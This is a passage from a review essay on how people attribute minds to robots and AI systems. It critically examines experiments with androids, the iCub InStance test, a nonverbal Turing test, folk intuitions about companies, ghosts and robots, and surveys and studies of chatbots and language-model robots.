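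A robot doesn't have to pass as human for people to see a mind in it. About half of Koban and Banks's participants said that Ray, a plainly mechanical humanoid, had a mind. Passing as human also isn't good evidence that people see a mind in a robot, unless they know that they are judging a machine.

In *Building artificial humans to understand humans*, Ishiguro and Nishio point out that people who meet an android cannot see its internal mechanism, so they may believe it is human. They conclude that there are two ways to define a human being, by organic mechanism and by appearance. Harnad's test uses neither definition, so a robot with visible bolts could pass it and a motionless android with perfect skin would fail. The question his test raises is interesting only if the judge knows, or could find out, that the candidate is a machine.

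A disclosure experiment would test Harnad's claim about everyday practice most directly. People would talk with an android that they took for a person, rate its capacities to plan and to feel, learn that it was a machine, and rate it again. A large fall in the ratings would show that people rely on something besides performance, because the performance would be the same. The android would have to run without an operator. Otherwise, participants would also learn that a real person had been talking through it, which could keep their ratings high.

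### Meeting the android more than once

The curtain was open for two seconds, and visitors spent less than a minute on average in view of the cameras before the interview. Jakub Złotowski, Ishiguro and colleagues instead had people interact repeatedly with either a very humanlike robot, Geminoid HI-2, or a machinelike one, which treated them either positively or negatively. Their 2015 article, *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, reports that the robot's attitude was the main influence on how much people liked it, especially if it was the machinelike one. People found both robots less eerie with repeated interactions.

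The fall in eeriness supports the suspicion that some reactions to lifelike robots come from unfamiliarity. The fall may not be specific to androids, though, since the machinelike robot became less eerie too. People may get used to the laboratory as well as to the robot, and they may give milder answers when asked the same questions several times.

In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Anthropomorphism in the Interaction Between Users and Robots*, which includes this experiment, Złotowski (2015) used measures closer to mind attribution than eeriness and liking are. He drew on research into dehumanization, which studies the qualities people deny to others they regard as less than fully human. These qualities are grouped into Human Uniqueness, which covers what sets people apart from other animals, and Human Nature, which covers what seems basic to being human, including emotion and sociability.

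In the android experiment in Złotowski's thesis, a robot's sociability affected how much people anthropomorphized it, but anthropomorphism did not simply rise with humanlike looks. In earlier experiments in the thesis, a robot got higher ratings for anthropomorphism when it seemed emotional, but not when it seemed intelligent or seemed to act intentionally. Koban and Banks likewise found that apparent feeling counted for more than competence. Even so, a person could find the sociable robot more humanlike in manner and still think it felt nothing.

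The finding about looks warrants more caution than the finding about manner. Two robots are too few to show how ratings change as a body becomes more humanlike, and an android and a machinelike robot differ in many ways besides their skin. The comparison of manner was cleaner because the friendly and unfriendly Geminoid had the same face and motors.

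## One robot body made to act more or less like a person

Researchers can isolate the effect of behavior by changing a robot's program while keeping its body the same. Złotowski and colleagues did this when they made one android friendly to some people and unfriendly to others. Researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa have done it repeatedly with iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike appearance and cameras in its eyes. They made iCub act more or less like a person, then measured whether people explained its actions by what it wanted or believed (the intentional stance) or by how it worked.

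### Picture stories with two explanations

Their measure is the InStance test, introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019). It has 34 picture stories, each made of three photographs of iCub doing something ordinary, such as grasping an object or looking at one. Two sentences under the photographs explain what the robot is doing. One gives a mechanical explanation, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. Participants move a slider from the middle toward the sentence they find more plausible. The researchers convert its position to a score from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental) and average the scores.

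Among 106 Italian speakers, most of whom had no experience of robots, the average score was 40.73. The most useful comparison is with 50, the neutral middle of the scale. Based on the published statistics, the average was about six and a half standard errors below 50, so people leaned toward mechanical explanations, and not by chance. Marchesi and colleagues showed that the average was reliably above 0 (p < 0.0001), but almost any set of answers would pass that test, because an average of 0 would require every participant to push every slider all the way to the mechanical end. They claimed only that people sometimes choose a mental explanation for what a robot does.

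How often they did so depended heavily on the story. Average scores ranged from 10 to 78 across the stories, although the robot and its facial expression were the same throughout. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that stories with other people in them did not differ from stories with iCub alone. However, they based this on an analysis that identifies items people answer in similar ways, which can't detect whether one kind of story gets higher scores than another. In their published averages, the 13 stories that include one or two people score about 50, and the other 21 score about 35. People seem more inclined to talk about a robot's intentions when it faces a person than when it faces a box.

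The answers also clustered toward the two ends of the slider, so the average of 41 reflects people explaining some stories mentally and a larger number mechanically, rather than finding every story slightly more mechanical than mental.

### Watching films with iCub

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2021), in *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience increases the likelihood of adopting the intentional stance*, tested whether iCub's behavior could change InStance scores. The preprint, which became a journal article in 2022, covers three experiments with 119 participants in total. Each person answered half of the InStance test, watched three documentary clips with iCub, and then answered the other half. They sat about 1.3 meters from the robot, and the clips lasted about four minutes in total.

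In two of the experiments, iCub acted like a companion. It greeted participants, introduced itself, asked their names and invited them to watch. A hidden operator managed the conversation, and the robot used its cameras to find participants' faces and make eye contact. At the climax of each clip it showed sadness, awe or happiness, with sounds that an actor had recorded. The remaining experiment removed this social behavior. With its cameras off, iCub described its own calibration in a synthetic voice, repeated the same movements, and beeped where it would otherwise have laughed or sighed.

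The two experiments with the companionable robot differed only in which stories participants answered before the films and which they answered after. This precaution matters because the stories vary so much in difficulty. If the easier ones came after the films, scores would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments in Singapore, one with each version of the robot (*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, 2024). The table gives the average scores from both countries.

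| Where | iCub's behavior | Before the films | After the films | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Humanlike | 41.7 | 54.1 | +12.4 |
| Italy | Machinelike | 43.4 | 45.0 | +1.6 |
| Singapore | Humanlike | 42.8 | 48.6 | +5.9 |
| Singapore | Machinelike | 43.9 | 43.0 | −0.9 |

The Italian gain of 12.4 points is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for four minutes of film. Each half of the test has 17 stories, so the gain is roughly equivalent to the average person switching two stories from a wholly mechanical explanation to a wholly mental one. Even after this gain, the average was only just past the middle of the scale.

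The people who met the machinelike robot were the control for mere exposure. They too sat beside a real iCub that moved and talked, watched the same clips and took the test twice, but their scores hardly changed. So time with a robot did not by itself lead people to explain its actions in terms of mental states.

This control is weaker because the machinelike iCub talked about calibrating itself, which is the kind of explanation found in the mechanical sentences. Hearing this could have nudged people toward those sentences and canceled a small gain from exposure. A silent robot that moved its head now and then would have been a more neutral comparison.

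The humanlike version also combined conversation, use of the participant's name, eye contact, a human voice and emotional reactions. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that the experience "presumably" gave people a "like-me" impression of the robot and a social bond with it, but any one of these ingredients might have produced the gain alone. The social version of NAO in the Tower of Hanoi experiment used a similar combination and had no clear effect in person. The study designs may explain part of the difference, since Marchesi and colleagues used the more sensitive one, comparing each person's answers with that person's earlier ones.

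Related experiments suggest that the score can depend on what people think they are doing with the robot as well as on how the robot behaves. Abubshait, Pérez-Osorio and colleagues (2021) had everybody do the same color-sorting task with iCub, but some believed they were collaborating with it and others that they were working for themselves. Those who believed they were collaborating were more likely to take the intentional stance afterward. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub increases the likelihood of adopting the intentional stance* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports higher scores after people and the robot had taken complementary roles in tracking and detecting targets.

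### The same script on another continent

In Singapore the researchers ran the same program on a different iCub and analyzed data from 52 people who met the humanlike version and 40 who met the machinelike one. Across both countries, the change in scores depended on the robot's behavior (F = 12.5, p < 0.001), which accounted for about 7 percent of the variation not explained by other factors. Nationality made no significant difference. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the effect generalizes across laboratories and continents.

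The Singapore replication is encouraging but not decisive. The gain there was about 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the gain in Italy. The significance test pooled the Singapore data with the Italian data behind the original finding, so it can't show whether the effect would have been significant in Singapore alone. The p-values for nationality were all above 0.07, which doesn't rule out a real difference between the countries.

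The researchers also excluded 20 of the 72 people who met the humanlike robot in Singapore, because its joints failed or it couldn't recognize faces behind masks. They excluded nobody from the machinelike group, whose members were on average eight years older. Neither the exclusions nor the age gap obviously explains the result, and the two groups began with similar scores, but they were separate samples and may have differed in other ways. Some of the Italian researchers also worked on the Singapore study, so it wasn't an independent check.

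The same article reports a second replication, a gaze-cueing task in which iCub itself served as the face and only one of its behaviors varied. Before turning toward one of two screens, the robot either looked participants in the eye or looked down at the desk. In Italy the gaze-cueing effect was 14 milliseconds with eye contact and 5 without it, and in Singapore it was 17 and 11. The effect of eye contact was significant (p = 0.002) and did not depend on the country.

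Marchesi and colleagues note that when other participants saw the robot's face on a computer screen, they followed its gaze whether or not it had looked at them first. Eye contact may therefore matter more when the robot is physically present, which would mean that presence and behavior work together. However, the screen and the physical robot were used in separate studies.

### Emotional or clever

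Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck (2014) had a NAO robot take part in a quiz with participants and independently varied its intelligence and emotionality, two qualities that humanlike robots usually show together. Only emotionality made the robot seem more humanlike. This study is very probably one of the earlier experiments in Złotowski's thesis, so the paper and the thesis experiment should not count as separate evidence.

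The result fits the films, which showed iCub's feelings but not its cleverness. A quiz may be a poor test of the effect of intelligence, however. People already expect machines to know facts, and a computer had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, so a robot that answers well may only seem like a good computer. People might respond differently to a robot that worked out why a friend was upset.

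The result also concerns humanlikeness in general. The researchers did not ask about pleasure, so it does not show whether people thought NAO was pleased to win.

### When the robot keeps doing the same thing

If four minutes with a lively robot can lead people to see more of a mind in it, a long session with a dull one might lead them to see less. Abubshait and Wykowska (2020), in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, tested this by having iCub do the gaze task 96, 176 or 256 times. On each trial, iCub opened its eyes, looked at the participant and turned to one of two screens. A trial took about five and a half seconds, so a session lasted from roughly nine minutes to more than twenty. Participants answered half of the InStance test, scored here from 0 to 10, before the session and the other half afterward.

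| Number of trials | Before | After | Change | Gaze-cueing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4.20 | 4.77 | +0.57 | 7.7 ms |
| 176 | 3.18 | 3.76 | +0.58 | 12.6 ms |
| 256 | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.08 | 15.3 ms |

People who had either of the two shorter sessions explained iCub's actions in slightly more mental terms afterward, but people who had the longest session did not. Abubshait and Wykowska draw on a theory that people humanize a thing partly because they want to understand it. By this reasoning, people lose that motive once the robot's behavior becomes predictable, and they go back to seeing it as a machine.

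The sample is too small to support much of this. The researchers had planned for 63 participants, but COVID-19 lockdowns stopped them at 27, or about nine per group. At that size, each change in the table has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so none of the gains is clearly different from zero, and the gap between the shortest and longest sessions is smaller than its standard error. Abubshait and Wykowska estimated a 30 percent chance of a real difference between the shortest and longest sessions and a 70 percent chance of one between the middle and longest, although they calculated the two figures differently. At most, the study shows that sitting opposite a repetitive robot for over twenty minutes did not noticeably raise scores.

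Gaze following, by contrast, if anything strengthened with repetition. Among people in the shortest session, those who started with higher InStance scores tended to follow iCub's gaze more, but this link weakened and seemed to reverse as sessions got longer. The evidence for that pattern is also weak. If it holds up, adding trials to measure reaction times more precisely may weaken the impression of a mind that the reaction times are meant to measure.

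The repetition study also complicates what the films suggested about exposure. In its shorter sessions, scores rose nearly six points on the 100-point scale with a robot that never spoke or showed feeling, as much as with the humanlike iCub in Singapore. The difference from the films may be noise, or eye contact, which the machinelike robot in the films never made, may be enough for a small gain.

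### Objections to the InStance test

Nobody knows what a person would score on the test, so we can't tell whether a rise from 42 to 54 takes a robot most of the way to how people explain each other or only a short part of it. Marchesi and colleagues tried to build a version with a human actor, but it didn't work. People don't explain a person's actions by the calibration of their motors, and participants said the task was very strange and the actor seemed robotic. They argue that a robot without a human shape would not work as a comparison either, because many of the mental sentences concern where iCub is looking or what it is surprised to see, which makes no sense for a machine without eyes. They say they wanted only a baseline for this one robot, against which later experiments could measure change.

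That reply is fair for a study that compares iCub with itself, as the film experiments do. But the absolute scores are still hard to interpret, and we would need them to say how much of a mind people see. *Human vs Humanoid*, a later experiment, avoided this problem by asking people whether each description fitted what a human or a humanoid robot was doing. The researchers could then compare how often and how quickly people accepted mental descriptions of each.

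The mechanical end of the slider may be closer to neutral than the mental end. Before the 2019 study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the sentences, without the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, close to the midpoint. Marchesi and colleagues then rewrote parts of 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage. If some mechanical sentences still read as fairly neutral, a participant could move the slider toward them without rejecting the idea that iCub has aims. The researchers acknowledge that the sentences need closer analysis. However, participants answered the test's items consistently (a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), and dropping any one story barely changed that figure.

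Datteri (2026) objects that such tests don't measure the intentional stance. Dennett's stance involves attributing mental states to a thing and also treating it as a rational agent, one that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Datteri argues that these two attributions are independent, and that experiments with robots tend to measure only the first. A participant who thinks iCub is curious might not expect it to act sensibly to satisfy its curiosity.

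This matters more to Dennett's readers than to those interested in whether people see minds in robots, who care about the attribution of mental states. Their larger problem is that the test can't distinguish believing that a robot has mental states from finding it convenient to talk as if it does. *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* (Datteri, 2025) points out that, on Dennett's view, two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will explain and predict its behavior identically even if only one of them believes the states are real. Both would therefore put the slider in the same place.

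Marchesi and colleagues accept this, and say that people may only be treating robots as if they had mental states. They also cite a 2017 survey by Thellman and others, in which participants explained the behavior of a person and a humanoid robot by much the same mental causes but were less confident in their judgments about the robot. A slider records which explanation someone prefers, but not how firmly they hold it.

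### A person or a program at the button

Marchesi and colleagues describe taking the intentional stance toward a machine as a form of the Turing test. Three of their IIT colleagues, Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska (2022), ran a test closer to Turing's original, with button presses in place of typed conversation. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, they tested whether people sharing a task with iCub could recognize humanlike timing in its responses. *Popular Science* describes the task as a shape and color game. Sometimes a person elsewhere controlled iCub's presses and sometimes a program did. Participants had to judge which it was, and the timing of the presses was their only useful clue.

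The method grew out of earlier work by Wykowska. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes experiments in which a robot pointed or looked toward something on a screen. The robot began to move either after a fixed delay or after a delay set by a person's key press, live or recorded. Participants could tell the two kinds of timing apart to some extent. A fixed delay is easy to recognize as a machine's because people can't repeat an action with identical timing even when they try.

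For the button task, the researchers removed that giveaway. Ciardo told IO+, in *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like*, that they programmed the robot by slightly varying the average profile of human responses, and that its timing still lacked some humanlike features. A program can easily fail to reproduce features such as the shape of the variation. Human response times usually cluster at the fast end, with a tail of slower ones. A program that adds random delays evenly around the average can match a person's average speed and amount of variation without producing that tail.

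The variation confused people. Inverse reports that participants were right only about half the time when the program was in control, no better than guessing. When a person was in control, they were right more than half the time. Wykowska concluded that the robot had passed this nonverbal version of the test.

Together, these two results don't show that the program passed the test. Participants who recognize the program half the time answer "a person" for the other half of its presses. If they answer "a person" more than half the time when a person is pressing, their answers depend at least slightly on who is pressing. For example, they might say "a person" for 60 of every 100 human sequences and 50 of every 100 programmed ones. The program would then look convincing by itself, but slightly less convincing than the person. Turing's own question was a comparison of this kind. The difference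 may be too small to be reliable, but chance performance on the programmed sequences alone doesn't show that people can't tell the two apart.

Even a perfect pass would reveal little about whether people see a mind in iCub, because participants were asked about the source of its behavior. Someone who answers "a person" is attributing a mind to an operator in another room, not to iCub. Someone who answers "a program" may still think that the robot wants to do well. Becoming convinced that a person is pressing the button could even make a participant less likely to see a mind in the robot, since the operator's thinking would already explain what it does.

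Earlier researchers had asked the same question about a face on a screen. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants judged whether a person or a computer was controlling a virtual character that followed their gaze between zero and six times out of six. The computer always controlled the character, and the person who participants thought might be controlling it was working for the experimenters. Because no person ever controlled the character, the study can show which gaze patterns people associate with a human but not how well they can recognize one, which the button task could show.

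An experiment could separate people's impressions of a robot's mind from their impressions of its operator's by telling everyone that the robot ran by itself. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) came nearer to this in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*. Their participants watched iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop and occasionally glancing at videos on a second monitor. For some viewers, its head and eyes replayed a person's irregular recorded movements, and for others they repeated a single pattern. Participants then took the InStance test while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupil size and response time predicted whether a person leaned toward mental or mechanical explanations. The researchers suggest that people differ in how much effort and flexibility they bring to interpreting a robot's behavior, so one viewer may see curiosity in a glance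 that another sees as mechanical.

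## Minds attributed without a body, and to language models in robots

Almost all the experiments described so far gave people a body to judge, if only in a picture, so they can't show whether people need one to attribute a mind. Philosophers have approached that question with imaginary cases, such as a ghost or a chair under a spell. Chatbots now provide a real case, because they talk fluently and have no body.

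### Whether a company can feel regret

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz proposed that people use different evidence for different mental states. To decide whether something has beliefs or intentions, people consider how it functions, meaning what affects it and what it does in response. To decide whether it has feelings, they also consider what it is physically. Philosophers call feelings "phenomenally conscious" states because there is something it is like to have them. A stronger version, the embodiment hypothesis, holds that people attribute feelings only to things with the right kind of biological body. If so, people would deny feelings even to a robot that could do everything a person can, and Harnad would be wrong that everyone already judges minds by performance.

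Knobe and Prinz studied which mental states people attribute to a company, which plans and decides but has no body of its own. People rated how natural sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sentences in which Acme intended, wanted or knew something sounded significantly more natural than sentences in which it felt joy or pain. People also found it natural to say that Acme regretted a decision, but not that it was "feeling regret". Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies.

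In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery pointed out that the paired sentences differed in two ways, because the ones without "feeling" also stated what the company was upset about or regretted. They moved that information into the sentences with "feeling" and asked 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh to rate the new versions.

| "Acme Corporation ..." | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Who tested it |
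|---|---|---|
| is upset about the court's recent ruling | 5.3 | Knobe and Prinz |
| is feeling upset | 1.9 | Knobe and Prinz |
| is upset | 3.0 | Sytsma and Machery |
| is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling | 3.9 | Sytsma and Machery |
| regrets its recent decision | 6.1 | Knobe and Prinz |
| is feeling regret | 2.8 | Knobe and Prinz |
| regrets | 3.2 | Sytsma and Machery |
| is feeling regret about its recent decision | 3.9 | Sytsma and Machery |

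The sentences with "feeling" were now rated higher, though neither difference was significant (p = 0.059 for upset and p = 0.15 for regret). Part of the reversal is an artifact, since "Acme Corporation regrets" is not a complete English sentence and would sound odd with any subject. Comparing all eight averages suggests that both changes mattered, although the two sets of ratings came from different people. Stating what the emotion was about raised ratings by 1.1 to 2.9 points, and adding "feeling" lowered them by 0.4 to 2.2.

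In a single experiment, Adam Arico tested sentences about McDonald's and about a man called Donald, with and without the word "feeling" and with and without a statement of what the emotion was about. According to Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, the word "feeling" had no effect, while stating what the emotion was about had a substantial one. People found it stranger to say that McDonald's was upset than that Donald was, but mainly when the sentence gave no reason. Knobe and Prinz had also come across the problem of wording in a follow-up, where people rated Acme "feeling" a sudden urge to advertise online at 3.9 and "experiencing" the same urge at 2.9, although both words are supposed to indicate phenomenal consciousness.

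Sytsma and Machery's broader objection was that companies don't behave like individuals. People may deny that a company feels joy because it can't do what joyful things do, such as smile, laugh or wag a tail. In another test, people gave "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" an average of 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" an average of 6.2. That gap, which doesn't take a theory of consciousness to explain, is about as wide as the one between the sentences about feelings and those about intentions.

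Sytsma and Machery also gave 48 students a story in which a stockbroker defines depression as a pause in activity after a setback, then says that Acme is in that state. The average rating was 4.1 for "Acme Corporation is depressed" and 4.0 for "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" (p = 0.85). The experiment had only about a three in four chance of detecting even a large difference, so it could have missed a modest one. But both averages were in the middle of the scale, so on average students neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected the idea of a depressed company, even after learning how it could fit the definition.

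Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally read sentences such as "the company is upset" as remarks about the people who work there. If so, the ratings don't show whether people can imagine the company itself having a mind, with or without feelings. Companies are also a poor test of whether people think a mind needs a body, because a company differs from a person in its behavior and the number of people in it, as well as in having no body.

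### An enchanted chair, a ghost and a robot that sees red

Knobe and Prinz had also tested an individual with a nonhuman body, a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind. The chair made plans and requests, and complained when people got its requests wrong. Asked whether it could feel happy or sad, people gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz inferred that people don't require a humanlike body and may only rule out things made up of other agents. Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation was that the chair behaves as an unhappy individual would.

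Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan asked people about the feelings of ghosts and spirits, which have no bodies, in experiments published in 2014 as "Phenomenal Consciousness Disembodied". In a post on The Brains Blog, *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, Phelan reports that people were no less willing to attribute happiness and anger to a ghost than to a physical human counterpart, as long as the ghost's states had the appropriate causes and effects. He writes that people will also attribute feelings to robots if the description makes clear how the robots function. He and Buckwalter concluded that ordinary people think of mental states in terms of their causes and effects, a view philosophers call functionalism.

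*Attribution functionalism*, an article in *Mind & Language*, criticizes the main experiments that favor the embodiment hypothesis on the same grounds. It reports two studies suggesting that the experiments' descriptions of things with bodies also implied that those things could do more than things without bodies. On this account, there is little compelling evidence that bodies affect whether people attribute feelings to a thing, except by showing people what it can do.

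The ghost is convincing evidence that people don't treat a living body as part of what "anger" means. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a ghost used to be a person. Most people have learned from stories that ghosts keep the grudges they died with, so participants need not work out from the ghost's behavior that it can feel. They need not work out that the chair has a mind either, because the story says so. A robot or a chatbot was never a person, and people have no such assurance that it has a mind.

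Eric Thomson, commenting on Phelan's post, objected that people can use function as evidence of a feeling without thinking that the feeling consists in the function. For example, a grandmother may feel pain in an arm amputated years ago. She would agree that damage to an arm usually causes such pain, but to her it is pain because of how it feels. The objection matters more for a theory of what feelings are than for explaining what leads people to attribute them. Harnad himself treats performance only as evidence of a mind.

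Knobe suggested in Scientific American that robots are a better test than companies, because it is easy to imagine a robot that acts much like a person but is physically very different. Sytsma and Machery also wanted to compare a simple, non-humanoid robot with a person in identical situations. In their 2010 study, which Reuter summarizes, people read about a robot called Jimmy that either told colors apart or avoided something painful. They tended to agree that Jimmy saw red (5.15 out of 7) but not that he felt pain (2.54). Philosophers mostly denied that he saw red either (3.48).

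Critics replied that "seeing red" is ambiguous. A supermarket scanner can tell red from other colors, and people might have meant only that. Sytsma and a colleague later asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red and got much the same rating, though a scanner arguably "experiences" red too if people understand the word loosely. Sytsma and Machery had suggested that people deny robots only states that feel pleasant or unpleasant, but Sytsma dropped the idea after further experiments. Whatever the right explanation, people attributed some of the states that philosophers classify as conscious, but not others, to a robot without a human shape.

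### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

People can judge a text-only chatbot only by its words. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 US residents about ChatGPT. About two thirds thought it had at least some possibility of being phenomenally conscious, and more frequent users attributed more consciousness to it. Those who saw it as more conscious also tended to attribute other mental states to it.

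The link with use could run in either direction. Long conversations with a language model may persuade people that it has some kind of mind, or people who readily see minds in machines may enjoy talking to one. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations. Regular users may also differ from other people in age, job or optimism about technology, which could also explain the link.

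The figure of two thirds also depends on counting every answer above the bottom of the scale. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked a more specific question of 825 adults, chosen to represent the US population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. One version of the question asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

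| Date | Public, median | Public, mean | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time (2024) | 5% | 16% | 1% | 12% |
| 2034 | 30% | 36% | 25% | 34% |
| 2100 | 60% | 58% | 70% | 61% |

The two surveys agree more than they seem to, although these answers look far more skeptical than the earlier ones. A median of 5 percent means at least half of the public gave a probability of 5 percent or more, so most people saw some possibility in this survey too. The 2024 means are well above the medians because a minority gave high probabilities. Most people neither rule out feelings in current AI nor think them likely, and a researcher can describe these views as either widespread belief or widespread doubt.

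Reuter argues that "consciousness" isn't an everyday term. It occurs about 21,000 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and others mean only being awake. In a database of conversations between children and their caregivers, "angry" occurs 718 times, while "conscious" occurs once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit. Dreksler and colleagues gave people a definition, which helps, but people who first meet a concept in a survey may not have had an opinion about it beforehand.

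The same survey asked which jobs an AI system could do at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book would need it. Most of the AI researchers didn't think any of the listed abilities required it. Many people apparently connect performance with feeling, as Harnad supposed, at least when the performance seems to require feeling. But someone who believes that only a feeling being could write a complex novel, and then reads one by a program, may conclude either that the program feels or that novels take less feeling than they thought.

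### Being told about a mind, and talking to one

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient raised ratings of its mind, which covered both thought and emotion, more than calling it autonomous did. The sentient description also did more to make people think that AIs deserve moral consideration, while the autonomous one did more to make AI seem threatening. People inferred autonomy from sentience more readily than sentience from autonomy.

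That last result fits the six studies of Ray, in which apparent feeling predicted a yes to "does it have a mind?" better than apparent competence did. People may think that anything that feels also wants things and acts on its wants, whereas a thing can act by itself without feeling anything, as a thermostat does. The experiments can't show how people decide that an AI is sentient, because participants had already read this in the description. People judging a real system have only its behavior, and perhaps its makers' claims, to go on.

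Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had people talk to a system before rating it. They recruited passersby at places such as community fairs, shopping areas and a museum, and gave each a phone with Jackie, a companion on the chatbot app Replika. Jackie had a drawn body and face, so the test wasn't quite text-only. Participants first rated how much of a mind AI has in general. They then read a description of Jackie as either a program drawing on a database or a thoughtful being with emotions, and chatted with it about whatever they liked for 15 minutes.

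Before the chat, people rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Afterward they rated Jackie at 3.92 and 2.29. The two sets of ratings are about different things, so the small drops don't show that talking to Jackie changed anyone's mind. But after a quarter of an hour of fluent conversation, in which some people asked Jackie outright whether it had a mind or was alive, ratings of its capacity to feel were near the bottom of the scale. Reading the description with the thoughts and emotions made people feel only somewhat more in step with Jackie, and it didn't make them more likely to think that Jackie could inspire or improve them.

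Low ratings for experience may come partly from the questions asked. Banks and Li used items from Gray and colleagues, whose list for experience includes hunger and pain. A person can be sure that a chatbot is never hungry without having any view about whether it is ever sad. Later researchers asked people to rate many capacities of a single being, instead of comparing beings on one capacity, and found three groups of capacities where Gray and colleagues had found two. Reuter describes these as bodily states such as hunger, pain and fear; social feelings such as pride and embarrassment; and perceiving, remembering and choosing. A single score for experience averages the first two groups, although people may rate a system without a body quite differently on each. Comparing a chatbot's score with a robot's would have the same flaw, since a robot has a body that could be damaged.

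### One language model as text, voice and robot

Researchers can isolate what a body adds by keeping the same language model and changing only what it speaks through. Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu did this in 2024 with 32 participants, who used a language model as a text chat, as a voice or through a social robot. The tasks were choosing something, generating ideas, getting something done and negotiating.

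The robot did best at building connection with people and helping them deliberate. It did worse at communicating logically and made some people anxious. It also led people to expect sophisticated nonverbal behavior. These results are about how the conversations went and what people wanted from them, not whether people saw more of a mind in the robot.

The same kind of model did the reasoning each time, so the weakness in logical communication may come from how the answers were delivered. People can scroll back through a written answer and compare its points, but they have to remember a spoken one, perhaps while watching a robot's arms move. Participants in the health interview also recalled less of what Pearl told them when it was in the room. If people judge a robot's intelligence partly by how well they follow what it says, a body could lower its ratings for agency even though the words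 are no worse.

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model in a robot could rate a conversation as people did, but it also gives a glimpse of how people respond to current models in robots. The researchers first analyzed conversations between 25 older adults, aged about 75 on average, and a Furhat robot that ran on ChatGPT. On five-point scales, the adults rated their enjoyment 4.0 on average but their comfort only 3.0. The comfort question asked whether talking to the robot had felt strange.

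Lockwood and colleagues then had four members of their own laboratory each talk for about eight minutes with a NAO running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the four rated it 4.2 out of 5 for intelligence, 3.5 for human likeness and 3.5 for strangeness, though they disagreed widely about strangeness. We can't infer what most people would think from four of the researchers' colleagues, and there was no text version to compare with the robot. Still, in both sets of conversations people could enjoy talking to a fluent robot while finding it odd, so neither reaction reliably predicts the other.

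### What fluent talk changes

In most of the earlier experiments, the robot followed a fixed script or was controlled by a hidden operator, so it had little behavior of its own to influence people's impressions alongside its body and looks.

People have far more behavior to judge when a robot uses a language model. They can change the subject, ask why, or return to something from ten minutes earlier, which a participant in the health interview could not usefully do. If a robot's looks and presence matter mainly when people have little else to judge by, they should matter less once the robot can talk about anything. Testing this prediction would require an experiment that varied both the robot's body and the quality of its conversation.

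A robot that runs on a language model also has no hidden human operator whom participants might be rating instead of the robot. But people have already formed opinions of chatbots by using them and reading about them, and a participant who learns that a robot runs on ChatGPT may transfer those opinions to the robot.

Language models also make claims about feelings, which people may take as evidence of a mind, much easier to generate. A model learns from human writing, in which people constantly mention what they feel, so it can produce a convincing remark about being lonely whether or not it feels anything. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a programmer had typed in NAO's claim to enjoy the game. A language model can make such claims unprompted, and some models will do so more than others. Experimenters who compare a chat window with a robot therefore have to check that both say the same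 things about themselves. Otherwise a single stray sentence could cause a difference in ratings.

Better conversation can make a robot's body seem worse. Lockwood and colleagues note that a body raises expectations about nonverbal cues, as Kim, Lee and Mutlu also found. People don't expect a chat window to nod, but a robot that discusses grief in well-chosen words while staring past the other person's shoulder falls short of the expectations its conversation has raised. Similarly, jerky movement revealed that Ishiguro's android in the café was a robot.

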